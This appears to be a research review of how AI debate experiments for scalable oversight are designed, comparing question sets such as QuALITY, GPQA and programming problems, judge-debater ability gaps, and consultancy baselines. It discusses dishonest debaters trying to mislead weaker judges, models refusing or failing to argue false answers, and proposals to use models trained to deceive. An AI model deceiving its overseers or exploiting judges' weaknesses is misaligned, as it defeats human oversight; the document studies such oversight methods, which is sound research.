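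The results apply better to factual disputes within a contested question. Two people who disagree about a policy may also disagree about what is in a report, and selective quotation should be less effective when the opponent can quote the report too. This works only if the judge has evidence that both sides accept as genuine. Khan and colleagues limit their conclusions to debates with verified evidence, and 81 percent of the judges who answered their survey said they relied mostly on the quotations. When the researchers removed the arguments and left only the quotations, their model judge became considerably more accurate. This is similar to the 2022 finding that snippets did at least as well without the writers' arguments.

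Some answers are hard to support with a quotation even when careful readers agree on them. Khan and colleagues found this problem in 26 percent of debate errors but only 5 percent of consultancy errors. Michael and colleagues raise a similar concern about knowledge that comes from many examples, such as an expert's intuition, which a debater may be unable to justify with a few pieces of evidence. Debate could lose some of its advantage on such questions.

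QuALITY's untimed readers disagreed on some of the questions that these filters removed, and experimenters could run the same debates on those. Accuracy would be a poor measure there, but the judge's confidence would be informative. If careful readers split three to two, a judge who has heard both sides argued well should end up unsure. The 2023 results give some reason to doubt that judges would. Even on questions that every untimed reader had answered correctly, judges who finished a human debate at least 95 percent confident were right only 88 percent of the time.

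## GPQA and other questions the judge can read in full

A judge who can read the full question needs the debaters only if the question is too hard to answer alone. Experimenters therefore look for questions that the judge can't answer but whose answers specialists have checked. The best-known source is GPQA (Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A), a set of four-option questions in biology, physics and chemistry. David Rein and colleagues released it in 2023, and five of its eight authors also worked on the human debates that Michael and colleagues ran that year.

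### Writing and checking the questions

People who had a PhD or were studying for one wrote the GPQA questions in their own fields. A second expert in the field answered each question and commented on it, the writer revised it once, and a third expert answered the revised version. These two experts agreed with the writer 65 percent of the time, or 74 percent if cases where the expert described having made a mistake count as agreement. Up to about a quarter of the questions may therefore be flawed, although some of the remaining disagreements are probably mistakes that the experts didn't notice.

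Three skilled non-experts also tried each question. They were scientists from other fields, with free use of the web and bonuses for right answers. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), they spent more than 30 minutes per question on average and scored only 34 percent, compared with 25 percent for guessing. This is a much stricter test than QuALITY's 45 seconds, because GPQA's non-experts had time to look things up. We can't tell from their scores whether they could have followed a good explanation, as a debate judge must.

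The extended set contains all 546 questions, the main set keeps 448 of them, and Diamond, the subset that most AI developers report, keeps 198. Diamond has one condition for each group of answerers:

- **Experts:** both answered correctly, or one did and the other had made a clear, demonstrable mistake.
- **Non-experts:** no more than one of the three answered correctly.

### Diamond's human scores depend on the votes behind it

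Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* and *USA* (2026), a paper on training language agents, both give human scores on Diamond as 65 percent for experts and 34 percent for non-experts, but those figures are for the extended set. Diamond includes only questions that at most one of three non-experts answered correctly, so the original non-experts cannot have scored above 33.3 percent on it.

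The rule also means that the experts could not have scored below 50 percent on Diamond, because at least one of the two experts answered each question correctly. *Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks* (2025) gives their score as 81.3 percent. If that is an average over both experts' answers, it fits 124 questions that both got right and 74 that only one did. More than a third of Diamond would then have qualified under the exception for clear mistakes.

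Experts who had no part in the selection did worse. In 2024, OpenAI recruited people with PhDs to answer Diamond questions and announced in *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) that its o1 model had beaten them. Human Progress' *In Awe Scientists Impressed by Latest ChatGPT Model o1* quotes a news report that puts the experts' score at just under 70 percent. That is more than 11 points below the original experts' score. A drop is expected from regression to the mean, since some of the original right answers were lucky, but the new experts may also have been less specialised or less motivated.

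New non-experts would probably score higher than the original ones, because some questions may have met the non-expert condition by luck. If non-experts had a 34 percent chance of answering each question correctly, about 73 percent of the questions would still meet the condition. The original non-experts would have scored 20 percent on those questions, while new ones would score 34 percent.

The size of the gap between naive judges and experts affects how much of it a debate seems to close. The recorded gap is at least 48 points on Diamond but 31 on the extended set. A debate that raised non-experts' scores by 15 points would therefore seem to close 48 percent of the gap on the extended set but at most 31 percent on Diamond. Experimenters using human judges need new scores for both non-experts and experts on the questions they use.

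Diamond is also small. With one judgment per question and accuracy around 75 percent, the difference in accuracy between two independent conditions has a standard error of about 4.4 points, so an advantage of less than 9 points could easily be due to chance.

### Which models are still weak enough to judge

The best models now solve nearly all of GPQA Diamond. Artificial Analysis gives GPT-6 Astra 96.3 percent, and Epoch AI's *RIP classic benchmarks* describes GPQA as clearly saturated. These models should make well-informed debaters, but if one of them is the judge, debate can add almost nothing to the judge's accuracy.

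Older and smaller models still score low enough that a debate could improve their accuracy as judges. Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* (2026) lists scores for 138 models as of September 2026. These scores are for questions with four options, so they understate what a judge would score in a two-sided debate. If a model either knows an answer or guesses at random, a model that scores *a* with four options should score (2*a* + 1) ÷ 3 with two. The table gives this estimate for some of the models.

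| Model | Score with four options | Estimated score with two | Most that debate could add |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 30.6% | 54% | 46 points |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 37.9% | 59% | 41 points |
| GPT-4o mini | 44.2% | 63% | 37 points |
| GPT-4o (November 2024) | 53.8% | 69% | 31 points |
| GPT-4.1 | 65.4% | 77% | 23 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, with reasoning | 72.2% | 81% | 19 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 85.6% | 90% | 10 points |
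| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 95.5% | 97% | 3 points |

The estimate assumes the wrong option is drawn at random, and a tempting wrong option would lower the two-option scores. Models around the level of GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o look like the most useful judges, because they have plenty to learn from a strong debater and can probably follow at least some of its arguments. It is less certain that the models at the top of the table could follow them.

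Another option is to use a recent model with its reasoning switched off. Grok 4 Fast scores 85.4 percent with reasoning and 62.1 percent without. Switching off reasoning doesn't necessarily make a model a worse judge. When Kenton and colleagues told judge models to reason step by step before deciding, accuracy stayed about the same or fell, although those models predate the ones trained specifically to reason.

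A judge with a lower test score than the debater won't necessarily benefit from debate. In Elasky and colleagues' programming experiments, debate helped when the debater model solved 74 percent of the problems alone and the judge solved 65 percent. It did not help when the debater solved 65 percent and the judge 52 percent, although that gap is wider. Whether the critic could tell right solutions from wrong ones better than the judge could predicted where debate would work, while the size of the gap in solving problems did not. This is only a hypothesis, since the experiments covered just five pairs of models, but the critic's advantage is easy to check before running any debates.

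Human judges can also still be weaker than the debaters. GPQA's non-experts scored close to chance, and the best models now score about 26 points higher than the experts OpenAI recruited. Even a chemist judging a chemistry debate may therefore know less than the debaters, which was not true when Rein and colleagues wrote the questions.

The gap also depends on the subject. In OpenAI's 2024 figures, o1 scored 33 points higher than GPT-4o in physics, 25 in chemistry and 8 in biology. An experiment with o1 as debater and GPT-4o as judge would have tested debate reasonably well on the physics questions but hardly at all on the biology ones. Each subject has few questions, so the exact gaps are uncertain.

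### Too easy for the judge or too hard for the debaters

Khan and colleagues had no such pair of models, because they finished their experiments months before OpenAI released o1. Before settling on QuALITY, they tried debate on ten public question sets, with GPT-4 as both debaters and judge. They also tested four ways of having one model answer alone, including showing it worked examples and asking it to reason step by step. Debate beat the best of these only on TruthfulQA, whose questions are designed to draw out common false beliefs.

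The comparison slightly favours the single model, because the best of four scores is partly due to luck. But Khan and colleagues also found no benefit with a weaker judge. On MMLU, a broad set of school and college questions, Claude 2 did no better after reading a debate between GPT-4 debaters than it did alone. They suspected it was too poor at weighing arguments.

The judge alone had scored above 70 percent on all ten sets, so Khan and colleagues tried GPQA, a harder set. GPT-4 scored below 40 percent on it, which left plenty of room for improvement. They report anecdotally that the debaters knew too little to argue persuasively and so did not help the judge.

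A simple model shows why both attempts were likely to fail. Suppose again that models either know an answer or guess. A judge that knows a share *j* of the answers scores (1 + *j*) ÷ 2 on two-option questions. Suppose the debaters know a share *d*, including everything the judge knows, and always manage to convince the judge when they know the answer. The judge's score then rises to (1 + *d*) ÷ 2, so:

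largest possible advantage over the naive judge = (*d* − *j*) ÷ 2

A model that scores 40 percent on four-option questions can answer about 20 percent of them without guessing. Debaters at GPT-4's level could therefore have added at most 10 points on GPQA, even for a judge that could only guess. On an easy four-option set, a judge that scores 70 percent alone can already answer 60 percent without guessing, so even perfect debaters could add at most 20 points. When the judge is the same model as the debaters, *d* equals *j* and the limit is zero on any set.

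The model doesn't account for arguments that help the judge work out an answer neither debater was sure of, or for debaters who know an answer but can't explain it. But the model does show that choosing harder questions isn't enough to solve the problem, because *d* usually falls along with *j*. Experimenters need a wider gap in ability between the debater and the judge. With GPT-6 Astra debating and GPT-4o mini judging, the limit on Diamond would be about 35 points.

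Concessions could make the problem worse, and Khan and colleagues could not prevent them on MMLU and similar sets. If debaters concede whenever they disagree with their assigned answer, the judge learns what the debater model already believes, which is nothing new to a judge of the same ability. On questions the model gets wrong, the honest debater concedes.

Filtering the questions can bring the difficulty back even with strong debaters. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used GPQA and two other expert-level sets, SuperGPQA and Humanity's Last Exam, but kept only questions on which two strong models gave different answers and one was right. Because exactly one model is right on each question, the debaters' average accuracy is 50 percent, however well they do on the full sets. Judges scored 49.2 percent after a standard debate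 and 62.1 percent when the two models could change their minds and look together for the source of their disagreement.

Comparing those two protocols is fair because their questions were chosen in the same way. But the 49.2 percent figure is a poor guide to how debate performs on GPQA as a whole, because the filter removed every question that both strong models had answered correctly. Those are the questions on which the models could most easily have helped a weaker judge.

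### Nine question sets in one experiment

Kenton and colleagues tested whether the QuALITY results carry over to other kinds of questions, using 128 questions from each of nine sets. In the main comparisons, Gemini Pro 1.5 was the debater and adviser, and the judges were Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro 1.0 and Gemini Pro 1.5. A separate test of persuasiveness also used the other three models as debaters.

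| Question set | Subject | What only the debaters see | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Science-fiction stories | The story | Best distractor |
| BoolQ | Yes-or-no questions on Wikipedia articles | The article | The other of yes and no |
| GPQA with explanations | Graduate science | An expert's explanation of the right answer | Random |
| GPQA | Graduate science | Nothing | Random |
| MMLU | School and college subjects | Nothing | Random |
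| TruthfulQA | Common false beliefs | Nothing | Random |
| GSM8K | School mathematics | Nothing | A faulty solution by a model |
| PrOntoQA | Artificial logic puzzles | Nothing | The right reasoning with statements negated |
| MMMU | College questions with images | Nothing | Random |

When a dataset had several wrong options, Kenton and colleagues generally kept one at random. The exception was QuALITY, where they reused 400 questions that Khan and colleagues had already filtered and cut to two options. They don't describe filtering the other datasets by difficulty. They used the full GPQA instead of the Diamond subset, left out MMLU's business ethics questions because these lacked clear answers, and kept only the 2,035 MMMU questions that came with an explanation.

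They give the accuracy figures only in charts, but they state which protocol did better and test the differences for significance. The table compares debate with the alternatives for each kind of question.

| Kind of question | Debate against consultancy | Debate against the naive judge |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden text (3 sets) | Better | Better for every judge except Gemma 7B, where it made no difference |
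| Visible text (5 sets) | Better | Worse for Gemma 7B; better for GPT-3.5 (p = 0.037); no significant difference for Gemini Pro 1.0 (p = 0.1); worse for Gemini Pro 1.5 |
| Images (1 set, Gemini Pro 1.5 as judge) | Better | No significant difference (p = 0.11) |

On the hidden-text sets, every judge did best when it could simply read the text.

Debate therefore consistently beats consultancy, but its advantage over the naive judge largely disappears when no text is hidden from the judge. GPT-3.5's gain is the only statistically significant one on visible text, and it is weak evidence because its p-value of 0.037 would not be significant after a standard correction for testing four judges.

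Kenton and colleagues regard GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro 1.0 as the most informative judges on the visible-text sets. They think that Gemma 7B was too weak to learn much from a debate, and that Gemini Pro 1.5 had no stronger model to learn from. They conclude that debate offers little or no benefit over direct answering on these questions.

### How much of the difference comes from the questions?

Some of this result must be due to the debaters' own ability, which limited how much debate could help. Gemini Pro 1.5 picked the right one of two answers on 84 percent of the visible-text questions. If a debate can at best bring the judge up to the debaters' level, a judge that scores 75 percent alone can gain only 9 points. With the 640 questions in the five visible-text sets, a difference of less than about 5 points would not have been significant if the two scores were independent, so debate would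 have had to deliver more than half of its maximum benefit to be detected. On the image questions, the same model, which was right 71 percent of the time, served as both debater and judge, so there was no difference in ability for debate to make up. That sample also had only 128 questions.

The random wrong answers probably left even less room for debate to help. When the wrong option is weak, judges can often find the right answer by elimination. Kenton and colleagues found that the honest side had an advantage in persuading judges, particularly on the visible-text sets, as one would expect if many of the wrong answers were hard to defend. They also found that judges' decisions on those sets depended less on the debaters' strength, probably because judges could already see which answer was better.

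Results on TruthfulQA hint that debate may help more when the wrong answers are more tempting. Its questions draw on common false beliefs, and it was the only set where debate beat the single model in the trials by Khan and colleagues. One exception out of ten could be luck, though, and neither experiment compared a random wrong option with a tempting one on the same visible questions.

A ceiling on accuracy can hide a gain from debate, but it cannot by itself explain why Gemini Pro 1.5 judged less accurately after a debate than it did alone. The debates must have changed some of its right answers to wrong ones. This harm is more likely to outweigh the benefit of debate when the questions are easy. If the judge is right 84 percent of the time, debate has to correct its wrong answers at more than five times the rate at which it changes right answers to wrong ones to break even. The same debates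 might have helped the judge overall on harder questions.

This explanation doesn't work for Gemma 7B, the weakest judge. It presumably had the fewest right answers to lose, yet debate made it worse when it could read the text and didn't help even when the text was hidden. A more likely explanation is that it has trouble using arguments.

Kenton and colleagues also read 24 debates that Gemini Pro 1.5 had judged wrongly, and found different causes in the two question sets. In 11 of the 12 PrOntoQA debates, the judge made logical errors, often after the honest debater had correctly pointed out the flaw in the other side's reasoning. Better questions would not have prevented these errors. In six of the 12 TruthfulQA debates, the question was ambiguous, and the dishonest debater won by choosing a reading that suited its answer. In the other six, the honest debater argued badly twice, the judge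 was inattentive twice and made a logical error once, and in the last debate the judge could not have settled the question without outside evidence.

Another possible cause, unrelated to the questions, is the judges' training. Developers tune models to answer questions directly and often choose between training methods by how well the models do this. Judging a debate is less familiar to them, so Kenton and colleagues suspect that the comparison favours direct answering and that some training as a judge might change the result.

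The cleanest way to separate these causes is to keep the same questions and change one other thing. Kenton and colleagues came close to this by using GPQA twice, once with explanations and once without. In the version with explanations, the debaters read an expert's account of the right answer, which gives them the knowledge that Khan and colleagues found missing. Kenton and colleagues report that the QuALITY results carried over to their other hidden-text sets, including this version of GPQA.

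The explanation informs the debaters, but it is also the only text they can quote, and an expert wrote it to show why one answer is right. The honest debater can quote almost any line of it, while the dishonest debater has to argue against it. In QuALITY, the story usually contains some lines that seem to support each answer. Debate is therefore likely to look better on GPQA with explanations than it would if the debaters simply knew the science.

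The flaws in GPQA reduce debate's measured advantage in both versions. If a quarter of the questions had no defensible answer and every protocol did equally well on those, the measured advantage would be a quarter smaller than on the sound questions. Using only the Diamond subset would reduce this problem but leave at most 198 questions.

### Giving only the debaters a tool

Experimenters can also create a gap between debaters and judge by giving a tool only to debaters, which doesn't require hiding a text or finding a weaker judge. In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) gave some debater models a calculator that the judge, GPT-4o mini, could not use. The questions were 100 school mathematics problems from GSM8K. The debaters are likely to know the answers, because such problems are easy for strong models, and the marking is more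 reliable than in GPQA, because each problem has a definite numerical answer.

They also replaced judge accuracy with a measure of how much a protocol rewards honesty. For each question, they compare the probability the judge assigns to the true answer when the AI argues for it with the probability the judge assigns to the false answer when the AI argues for that. In its simplest form, the score is the difference between the logarithms of the two. If the judge believes an honest AI with probability 0.8 and a dishonest one with probability 0.6, the score is log 0.8 − log 0.6, or about 0.29. The score is zero if the judge believes the AI equally whether it is honest or dishonest.

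Debate scored highest of the protocols Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tested, and consultancy scored below a naive judge. Changing the number of turns made no significant difference. They describe the experiment as a small demonstration. A calculator is a modest advantage on problems where the judge can do much of the arithmetic itself. A tool that runs programs or searches the scientific literature could give a much larger advantage on harder questions. That advantage would still be artificial, as it is when a story is hidden from the judge, but the judge would see the whole problem.

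## Invented wrong answers and models' own mistakes in code and logic

QuALITY and GPQA come with wrong options that people wrote. Most programming problems and logic puzzles come with only a right answer, so the experimenter has to either ask a model to invent a wrong one or have a model attempt the problem and use any mistakes it makes. A model will readily defend its own mistake, but an experimenter who uses an invented answer has to find a debater willing to argue for it.

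### False outputs for judges who cannot program

A group at New York University wanted to test debate across a very large gap in expertise, so it asked people with no programming experience to judge questions about code. *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* describes two pilots with five judges, all of whom had worked on the experiments of Khan and colleagues. Each question showed a short Python function, an input and two possible outputs. The true output came from the dataset, and GPT-4 wrote a plausible false one. Each pilot had four questions. Every judge took part in two debates and two consultancies, for a total of 10 of each.

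The first pilot used HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises, with GPT-4 Turbo as debater and adviser. In one exercise, a function counts the even and odd palindromes (numbers that read the same backwards) below its input and returns the two counts as a pair, even count first. For the input 12, the options were (4, 6) and [10, 2].

The even palindromes below 12 are 2, 4, 6 and 8, and the odd ones are 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11, so the function returns (4, 6). But a judge could choose that answer without understanding the code, because the function's last line puts the two counts in round brackets and the false answer has square ones. The false answer would also require ten even palindromes among eleven numbers, only five of which are even. A debater can do little to defend such an answer, and one judge reported that the debater assigned to it had admitted it was implausible.

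GPT-4 invented better wrong answers for other questions. One function computes a sequence in which each number is the sum of the previous three, and it returns 24. The false output was 21, which a reader would get by confusing this sequence with the Fibonacci sequence, where each number is the sum of the previous two.

Another function appears to convert numbers to a different base, and the options for 8 in base 3 were 22 and 222. The correct conversion is 22, but the published code returns 222 because it subtracts the base at each step instead of dividing by it. Both of the judges' mistakes in the first pilot's debates were on this question. The group did not publish which answer it had marked as correct, so either a tempting answer misled the judges or the marked answer was wrong.

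| | First pilot: HumanEval, GPT-4 Turbo | Second pilot: APPS, Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|
| Right judgments, debate | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Right judgments, consultancy | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Confidence in the right answer, debate | 75.5% | 65.5% |
| Confidence in the right answer, honest adviser | 84% | 65.6% |
| Confidence in the right answer, dishonest adviser | 80% | 87.5% |

With so few judgments, consultancy's lead over debate could easily be chance. The results with dishonest advisers are more informative. Judges' average confidence across all consultancies was 82 percent in the first pilot and 70 percent in the second, which fits the figures in the table only if five advisers were dishonest in the first pilot and two in the second. The judges got all seven of those cases right. (In the second pilot, two confidence ratings that average 87.5 percent must both be at least 75.) If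 the advisers had fooled judges 40 percent of the time, as people did in the 2023 story experiment, the chance of seven right judgments in a row would have been about 3 percent.

### Why the group stopped

After the first pilot, the group moved to APPS, a set of much harder programming problems, and replaced GPT-4 Turbo with Claude 3 Opus. Claude refused to argue the dishonest side if anything in its instructions hinted at misleading the judge, so the group removed those hints. Claude still often refused or switched sides on easy questions, which it could usually answer correctly. On hard questions it defended the false output more often, but the honest side started making mistakes.

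The group tried to help by giving the models a step-by-step record of what the code did. Another copy of Claude altered the dishonest side's record to fit the false output. The arguments improved only slightly. One adviser claimed that 14 is less than 5, and the judge took this as a sign of lying.

The group never found a difficulty level at which the honest side was reliable and the dishonest side was persuasive, and it dropped the project in that form. In the story experiments, the dishonest side could usually quote real lines. But a function has only one output for a given input, so any argument for a different output must include a false step. The dishonest side had to hide that step, and models trained to be honest were bad at this.

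The postmortem does not count the pilots as evidence against debate. It concludes that the test was invalid because judges did so well in consultancy, which suggested that the persuasive dishonest models the test was supposed to include were missing. The seven failed deceptions support that conclusion, which also means that the debate scores can't count in debate's favour. The postmortem suggests repeating the experiment with models not trained against misleading people, or with models specially trained to deceive.

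### Using the stronger model's own errors

Elasky and colleagues designed an experiment that needs no deliberate deception. A stronger model, the proposer, solves a problem and defends its solution. Another copy of the model, the critic, reads the solution and decides whether to agree. A weaker model then judges whether the solution is correct. This setup stretches the usual meaning of debate, because nobody argues the other side when the critic agrees. The researchers compare it with open consultancy, in which the proposer defends its solution without a critic.

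The 976 programming problems came from CodeContests+, a set of competition problems where a program counts as correct if it passes hidden tests. In each of the 120 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, the solver has to infer a rule from example grids of coloured squares and produce a new grid with every square correct.

They scored the judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to how well a judge handles right and wrong solutions. Suppose the judge accepts *a* right solutions and rejects *d* wrong ones, and makes *m* mistakes of either kind. Then:

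F1 for right solutions = 2*a* ÷ (2*a* + *m*)

F1 for wrong solutions = 2*d* ÷ (2*d* + *m*)

Macro-F1 is the average of the judge's F1 scores for right and wrong solutions. If 60 of 100 solutions are right and the judge accepts all 100, its accuracy is 60 percent. Its F1 is 75 percent for right solutions and 0 percent for wrong ones, so its macro-F1 is 37.5 percent.

*When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) gives the macro-F1 scores for each protocol. The table combines these scores with each model's accuracy when it solves the problems alone. The numbers in the Qwen and gpt-oss names are the models' sizes in billions of parameters.

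| Task | Proposer and critic (solo score) | Judge (solo score) | Consultancy | Debate | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B (73.7%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | 69.2 | 83.3 | 14.0 |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro (62.5%) | Gemini 3 Flash (12.5%) | 76.6 | 90.6 | 14.0 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 (60.5%) | Claude Opus 4.5 (28.8%) | 61.5 | 77.3 | 15.7 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B (67.7%) | gpt-oss-20B (59.0%) | 77.7 | 79.1 | 1.4 |
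| Code | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | Qwen3-4B (52.0%) | 74.1 | 73.9 | −0.2 |

The first three gains are statistically significant, but with so few puzzles, the two logic gains could plausibly be anywhere from 6 to about 25 points. The other two gains are not significant, and the experiment would probably have detected either one if it were larger than 3 to 5 points.

Debate's gains over consultancy came mainly from wrong solutions. The reported error rates imply that the larger Qwen judge accepted about 61 percent of wrong solutions after consultancy and 33 percent after debate. For Opus, the share fell from about 70 to 47 percent.

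### A critic who knows more and a judge who checks

Debate helped where the critic could tell right solutions from wrong ones better than a judge who saw only the solution. Elasky and colleagues propose a second condition, that the judge must check what the critic says instead of just summarising it. To measure this, they had Claude Opus read samples of the judges' correct verdicts and record whether the judge had worked anything out for itself. The critic's lead in this table is calculated from their error rates.

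| Proposer and judge | Critic's lead over the judge in macro-F1 | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate | Debate's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | about 20 | 99% | 98% | 14.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | about 18 | 88% | 91% | 14.0 |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | about 12 | 100% | 100% | 15.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | about −6 | 82% | 31% | 1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | about 1 | 67% | 53% | −0.2 |

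In one successful debate, the program had to build a tree, a branching diagram of *n* points, in which the numbers of points at or below each point add up to a given total *s*. This total is always at least 2*n* − 1, but the program rejected only totals below *n*. Without a critic, the judge tried the examples in the problem statement and a trivial case, and accepted the program. In the debate, the critic pointed out the true minimum. The judge then tried *n* = 3 and *s* = 3, saw that the program built a tree with a total of 5, and rejected the program.

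The gpt-oss judge failed in a case that looks just as easy. The critic correctly warned that the program gave the wrong output when its input was zero. The judge wrongly stated in a table that the program treated zero as a special case, and it accepted the program with 99 percent confidence.

The evidence can't separate the effects of the two conditions, because both held for the same three pairs and failed for the other two. It is also unclear how much the checking matters. On the three successful pairs, the judge's macro-F1 after a debate was within 3 points of the critic's, as one would expect if the judge simply adopted the critic's verdict. In their post, Elasky and colleagues suspect that judges are largely rubber-stamping the critic. The critic's lead is therefore the better-supported part of the explanation.

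Some of the gain also came from a weak consultancy baseline. The judge's instructions were to treat the proposer's defence as biased and to verify the solution independently. When Elasky and colleagues removed these and similar instructions for the larger Qwen pair, the consultancy score rose by 8 points and the debate score barely changed, so the gain fell from 14.0 to 7.3 points. They consider 7.3 the more reliable estimate. With the original instructions and a judge as strong as the critic, the gain was 3.3 points. Removing the instructions as well reduced it to 1.9 points, which was no longer significant.

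On maths problems, which they added later, whether debate helped depends on the baseline. For gpt-oss, debate scored 74.6, which was higher than consultancy (68.2) but no better than showing the judge only the proposed solution, with no speeches (75.0). The critic had only made up for the harm done by the proposer's one-sided defence. On the three successful pairs in code and logic, debate also beat the solution alone, by 15 to 19 points.

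### Should an adviser have to defend a falsehood?

Roger (2024) argues in *Open consultancy* that assigning the adviser the wrong answer half the time makes consultancy needlessly weak. Roger says researchers should compare debate with an adviser that chooses its own side and is rewarded in training for being convincing.

Suppose a judge believes an adviser 80 percent of the time when it argues for the truth and 60 percent of the time when it argues for a falsehood. If the adviser is assigned each side equally often, the judge is right in 80 percent of the honest cases and 40 percent of the dishonest ones, or 60 percent overall. If the adviser can choose its side and aims only to be believed, it will always argue for the truth, and the judge will be right 80 percent of the time. Roger would then use the adviser's choice, rather than the judge's verdict, as the answer to new questions. In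 this example, that choice is always right. The argument applies even to an AI system that would prefer to deceive, because its training rewards whatever persuades the judge.

If the two numbers are swapped, so that the falsehood is more convincing, the judge scores 40 percent with assigned sides and 20 percent with an adviser who can choose, because that adviser always argues for the falsehood. Akbir Khan, replying to Roger, saw no reason to assume that the truth is more convincing in consultancy. A non-expert who hears only one side has nothing to compare it with, and Khan could make a plausible case to such a judge that the square root of 3 is rational or that it is irrational. Roger agreed that open consultancy will probably do worse than debate with very capable AI systems, but thought only experiments could show when that begins to matter.

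Assigning falsehoods lets researchers test this worst case without waiting for a deceptive model. It also makes the scores easier to interpret. Another reply to Roger, from a researcher who had used consultancy as a baseline, pointed out that if an adviser is right 90 percent of the time, a judge can score 90 percent by always agreeing, without supervising anything. When Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues let Claude 3.5 Sonnet choose its side on school maths problems, it did argue for the right answer more than 90 percent of the time. They warn that results with free choice depend heavily on how honest today's models happen to be.

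Experiments that randomly assign sides also can't measure how much people defer to a model they know is usually right, because the judge has no reason to trust the adviser. Recchia and colleagues studied this deference by showing people answers that the model actually gave, when they knew the model was usually right. On questions where the model was right 75 percent of the time, people who could question it were right 71 percent of the time, significantly less often than if they had simply agreed with it. They moved towards the model's answer even when it was wrong, although only about half as far as when it was right.

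Assigning sides therefore suits experiments on whether a judge can resist a liar, and letting the model choose its side suits experiments on whether a judge can catch an honest mistake. Elasky and colleagues studied honest mistakes. Their baseline is harder to beat than ordinary consultancy because the adviser never has to argue against its own view, but easier to beat than the one Roger proposed because they did not train the adviser to persuade.

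Julian Michael objected in a comment on their post that without opposing sides the protocol was no longer adversarial debate and sounded more like a grader with extra help. The post's results give this some support, since the critic's opening statement produced essentially all of the benefit and letting the two models reply to each other added nothing measurable. The gains are good evidence that an independent check helps a weaker judge, but they don't show much about how the judge would cope with a critic that tried to mislead it.

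### What natural mistakes change

When experimenters supply a wrong answer for every question, wrong answers are spread evenly across easy and hard questions. The stronger model's own mistakes come mostly from problems that are hard for it, so a judge can score better by distrusting any solution to a problem that looks hard, without finding a flaw in it. The weaker judge will also tend to struggle with these problems, so it is least able to check solutions where mistakes are most common.

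The critic is a copy of the proposer, so it struggles with them too. The reported rates imply that critics endorsed between 22 and 53 percent of wrong solutions, depending on the model, which means both models told the judge that those solutions were right. Assigning sides prevents this because one debater always argues for the correct answer, although perhaps badly.

This also makes critics hard to compare. In the larger Qwen pair, the judge's recall (the share of cases of a given kind that it identified) was 88 percent when the critic was right and 47 percent when it was wrong, compared with 78 and 52 percent in the smaller pair. Elasky and colleagues point out that a better critic makes fewer mistakes, and that those it still makes are probably on harder questions. The larger pair's lower recall when the critic was wrong therefore doesn't show that a better critic does more damage when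 it errs.

If two models each write a solution, both may be wrong. Elasky and Nakasako tested this case in an earlier experiment, with GPT-5-mini as both debaters and the weaker GPT-5-nano as a judge that could reject both solutions. On programming tasks where both solutions were wrong, the judge gave the right verdict 62 percent of the time when the models defended their solutions separately, but only 11 percent when they debated. Elasky and Nakasako suggest that the judge saw two confident models answering each other's objections and assumed that one of them must be right. An experiment that always pairs a right answer with a wrong one would not reveal this weakness, because the assumption would always be correct.

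The share of wrong answers also changes with the model and the task. In the same experiment, both GPT-5-mini solutions were right in 82 percent of the programming rounds and 44 percent of the logic rounds, compared with 67 and 6 percent for a smaller Qwen model. A judge that accepted every solution would therefore score from 6 to 82 percent. Experimenters who use natural mistakes have to calculate a new guessing baseline for every model and dataset, while those who pair one right answer with one wrong answer can keep it at 50 percent.

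Accuracy alone can therefore mislead, but so can macro-F1. Michael pointed out that it gives higher scores to judges who accept and reject about equally often, and consultancy makes judges accept more. If half of the solutions are right, a judge who accepts at random half of the time gets a macro-F1 of 50 percent, while one who accepts at random 90 percent of the time gets about 40 percent. Debate could appear to beat consultancy by about 10 points even if neither judge had learned anything.

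Elasky and colleagues replied that this explains very little of their result. In the larger Qwen pair, the judge accepted 86.4 percent of solutions in consultancy and 79.0 percent in debate, and judges guessing at random with those acceptance rates would differ in accuracy by only about 1 point. They also calculated balanced accuracy, the average of the share of right solutions accepted and the share of wrong ones rejected. A judge guessing at random scores 50 percent on this measure, however often it accepts. Debate beat consultancy by 13.1 to 14.3 points of balanced accuracy for the three successful pairs, so the improvement is real. The gains in plain accuracy were 7.6 to 10.9 points, and these are the figures to compare with the 10-point gains in the story experiments, although those experiments used a different kind of consultancy.

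Finally, a supposed natural mistake may actually be correct, because hidden tests decide which programs are wrong and the tests can contain errors. In one task from BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 Python problems, the instructions specify one value per day, including both end dates. January 1 to January 10 should therefore give 10 values, but the test required 9. Both debaters' programs produced 10 and the judge accepted them, but the test marked them all wrong.

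When Elasky and colleagues reviewed the whole set with the help of AI models, they found problems in 57 percent of the tasks. They argue that such errors hurt debate more than consultancy, because a critic can win by attacking a sound program that fails a faulty test. In maths problems, by contrast, a solution can reach the right final answer through nonsensical steps, and a critic who correctly objects to those steps will be marked wrong.

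## Judge models that may have seen the material in training

A judge that already knows a story has little need for a debate about it. Michael and colleagues raised this problem in a footnote to their 2023 experiment. QuALITY's stories are freely available on Project Gutenberg, so they are probably in GPT-4's training data. This was not a problem in their experiment, because GPT-4 was only a debater, and debaters read the whole story anyway. But if a model were the judge, it might be hard to guarantee that it relied on the debate rather than on what it already knew.

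Khan and colleagues used both human and model judges, and took most of their stories from the 1950s to the 1970s. The human judges were unlikely to have read stories that old, but a model trained on much of the internet could have seen them despite their age.

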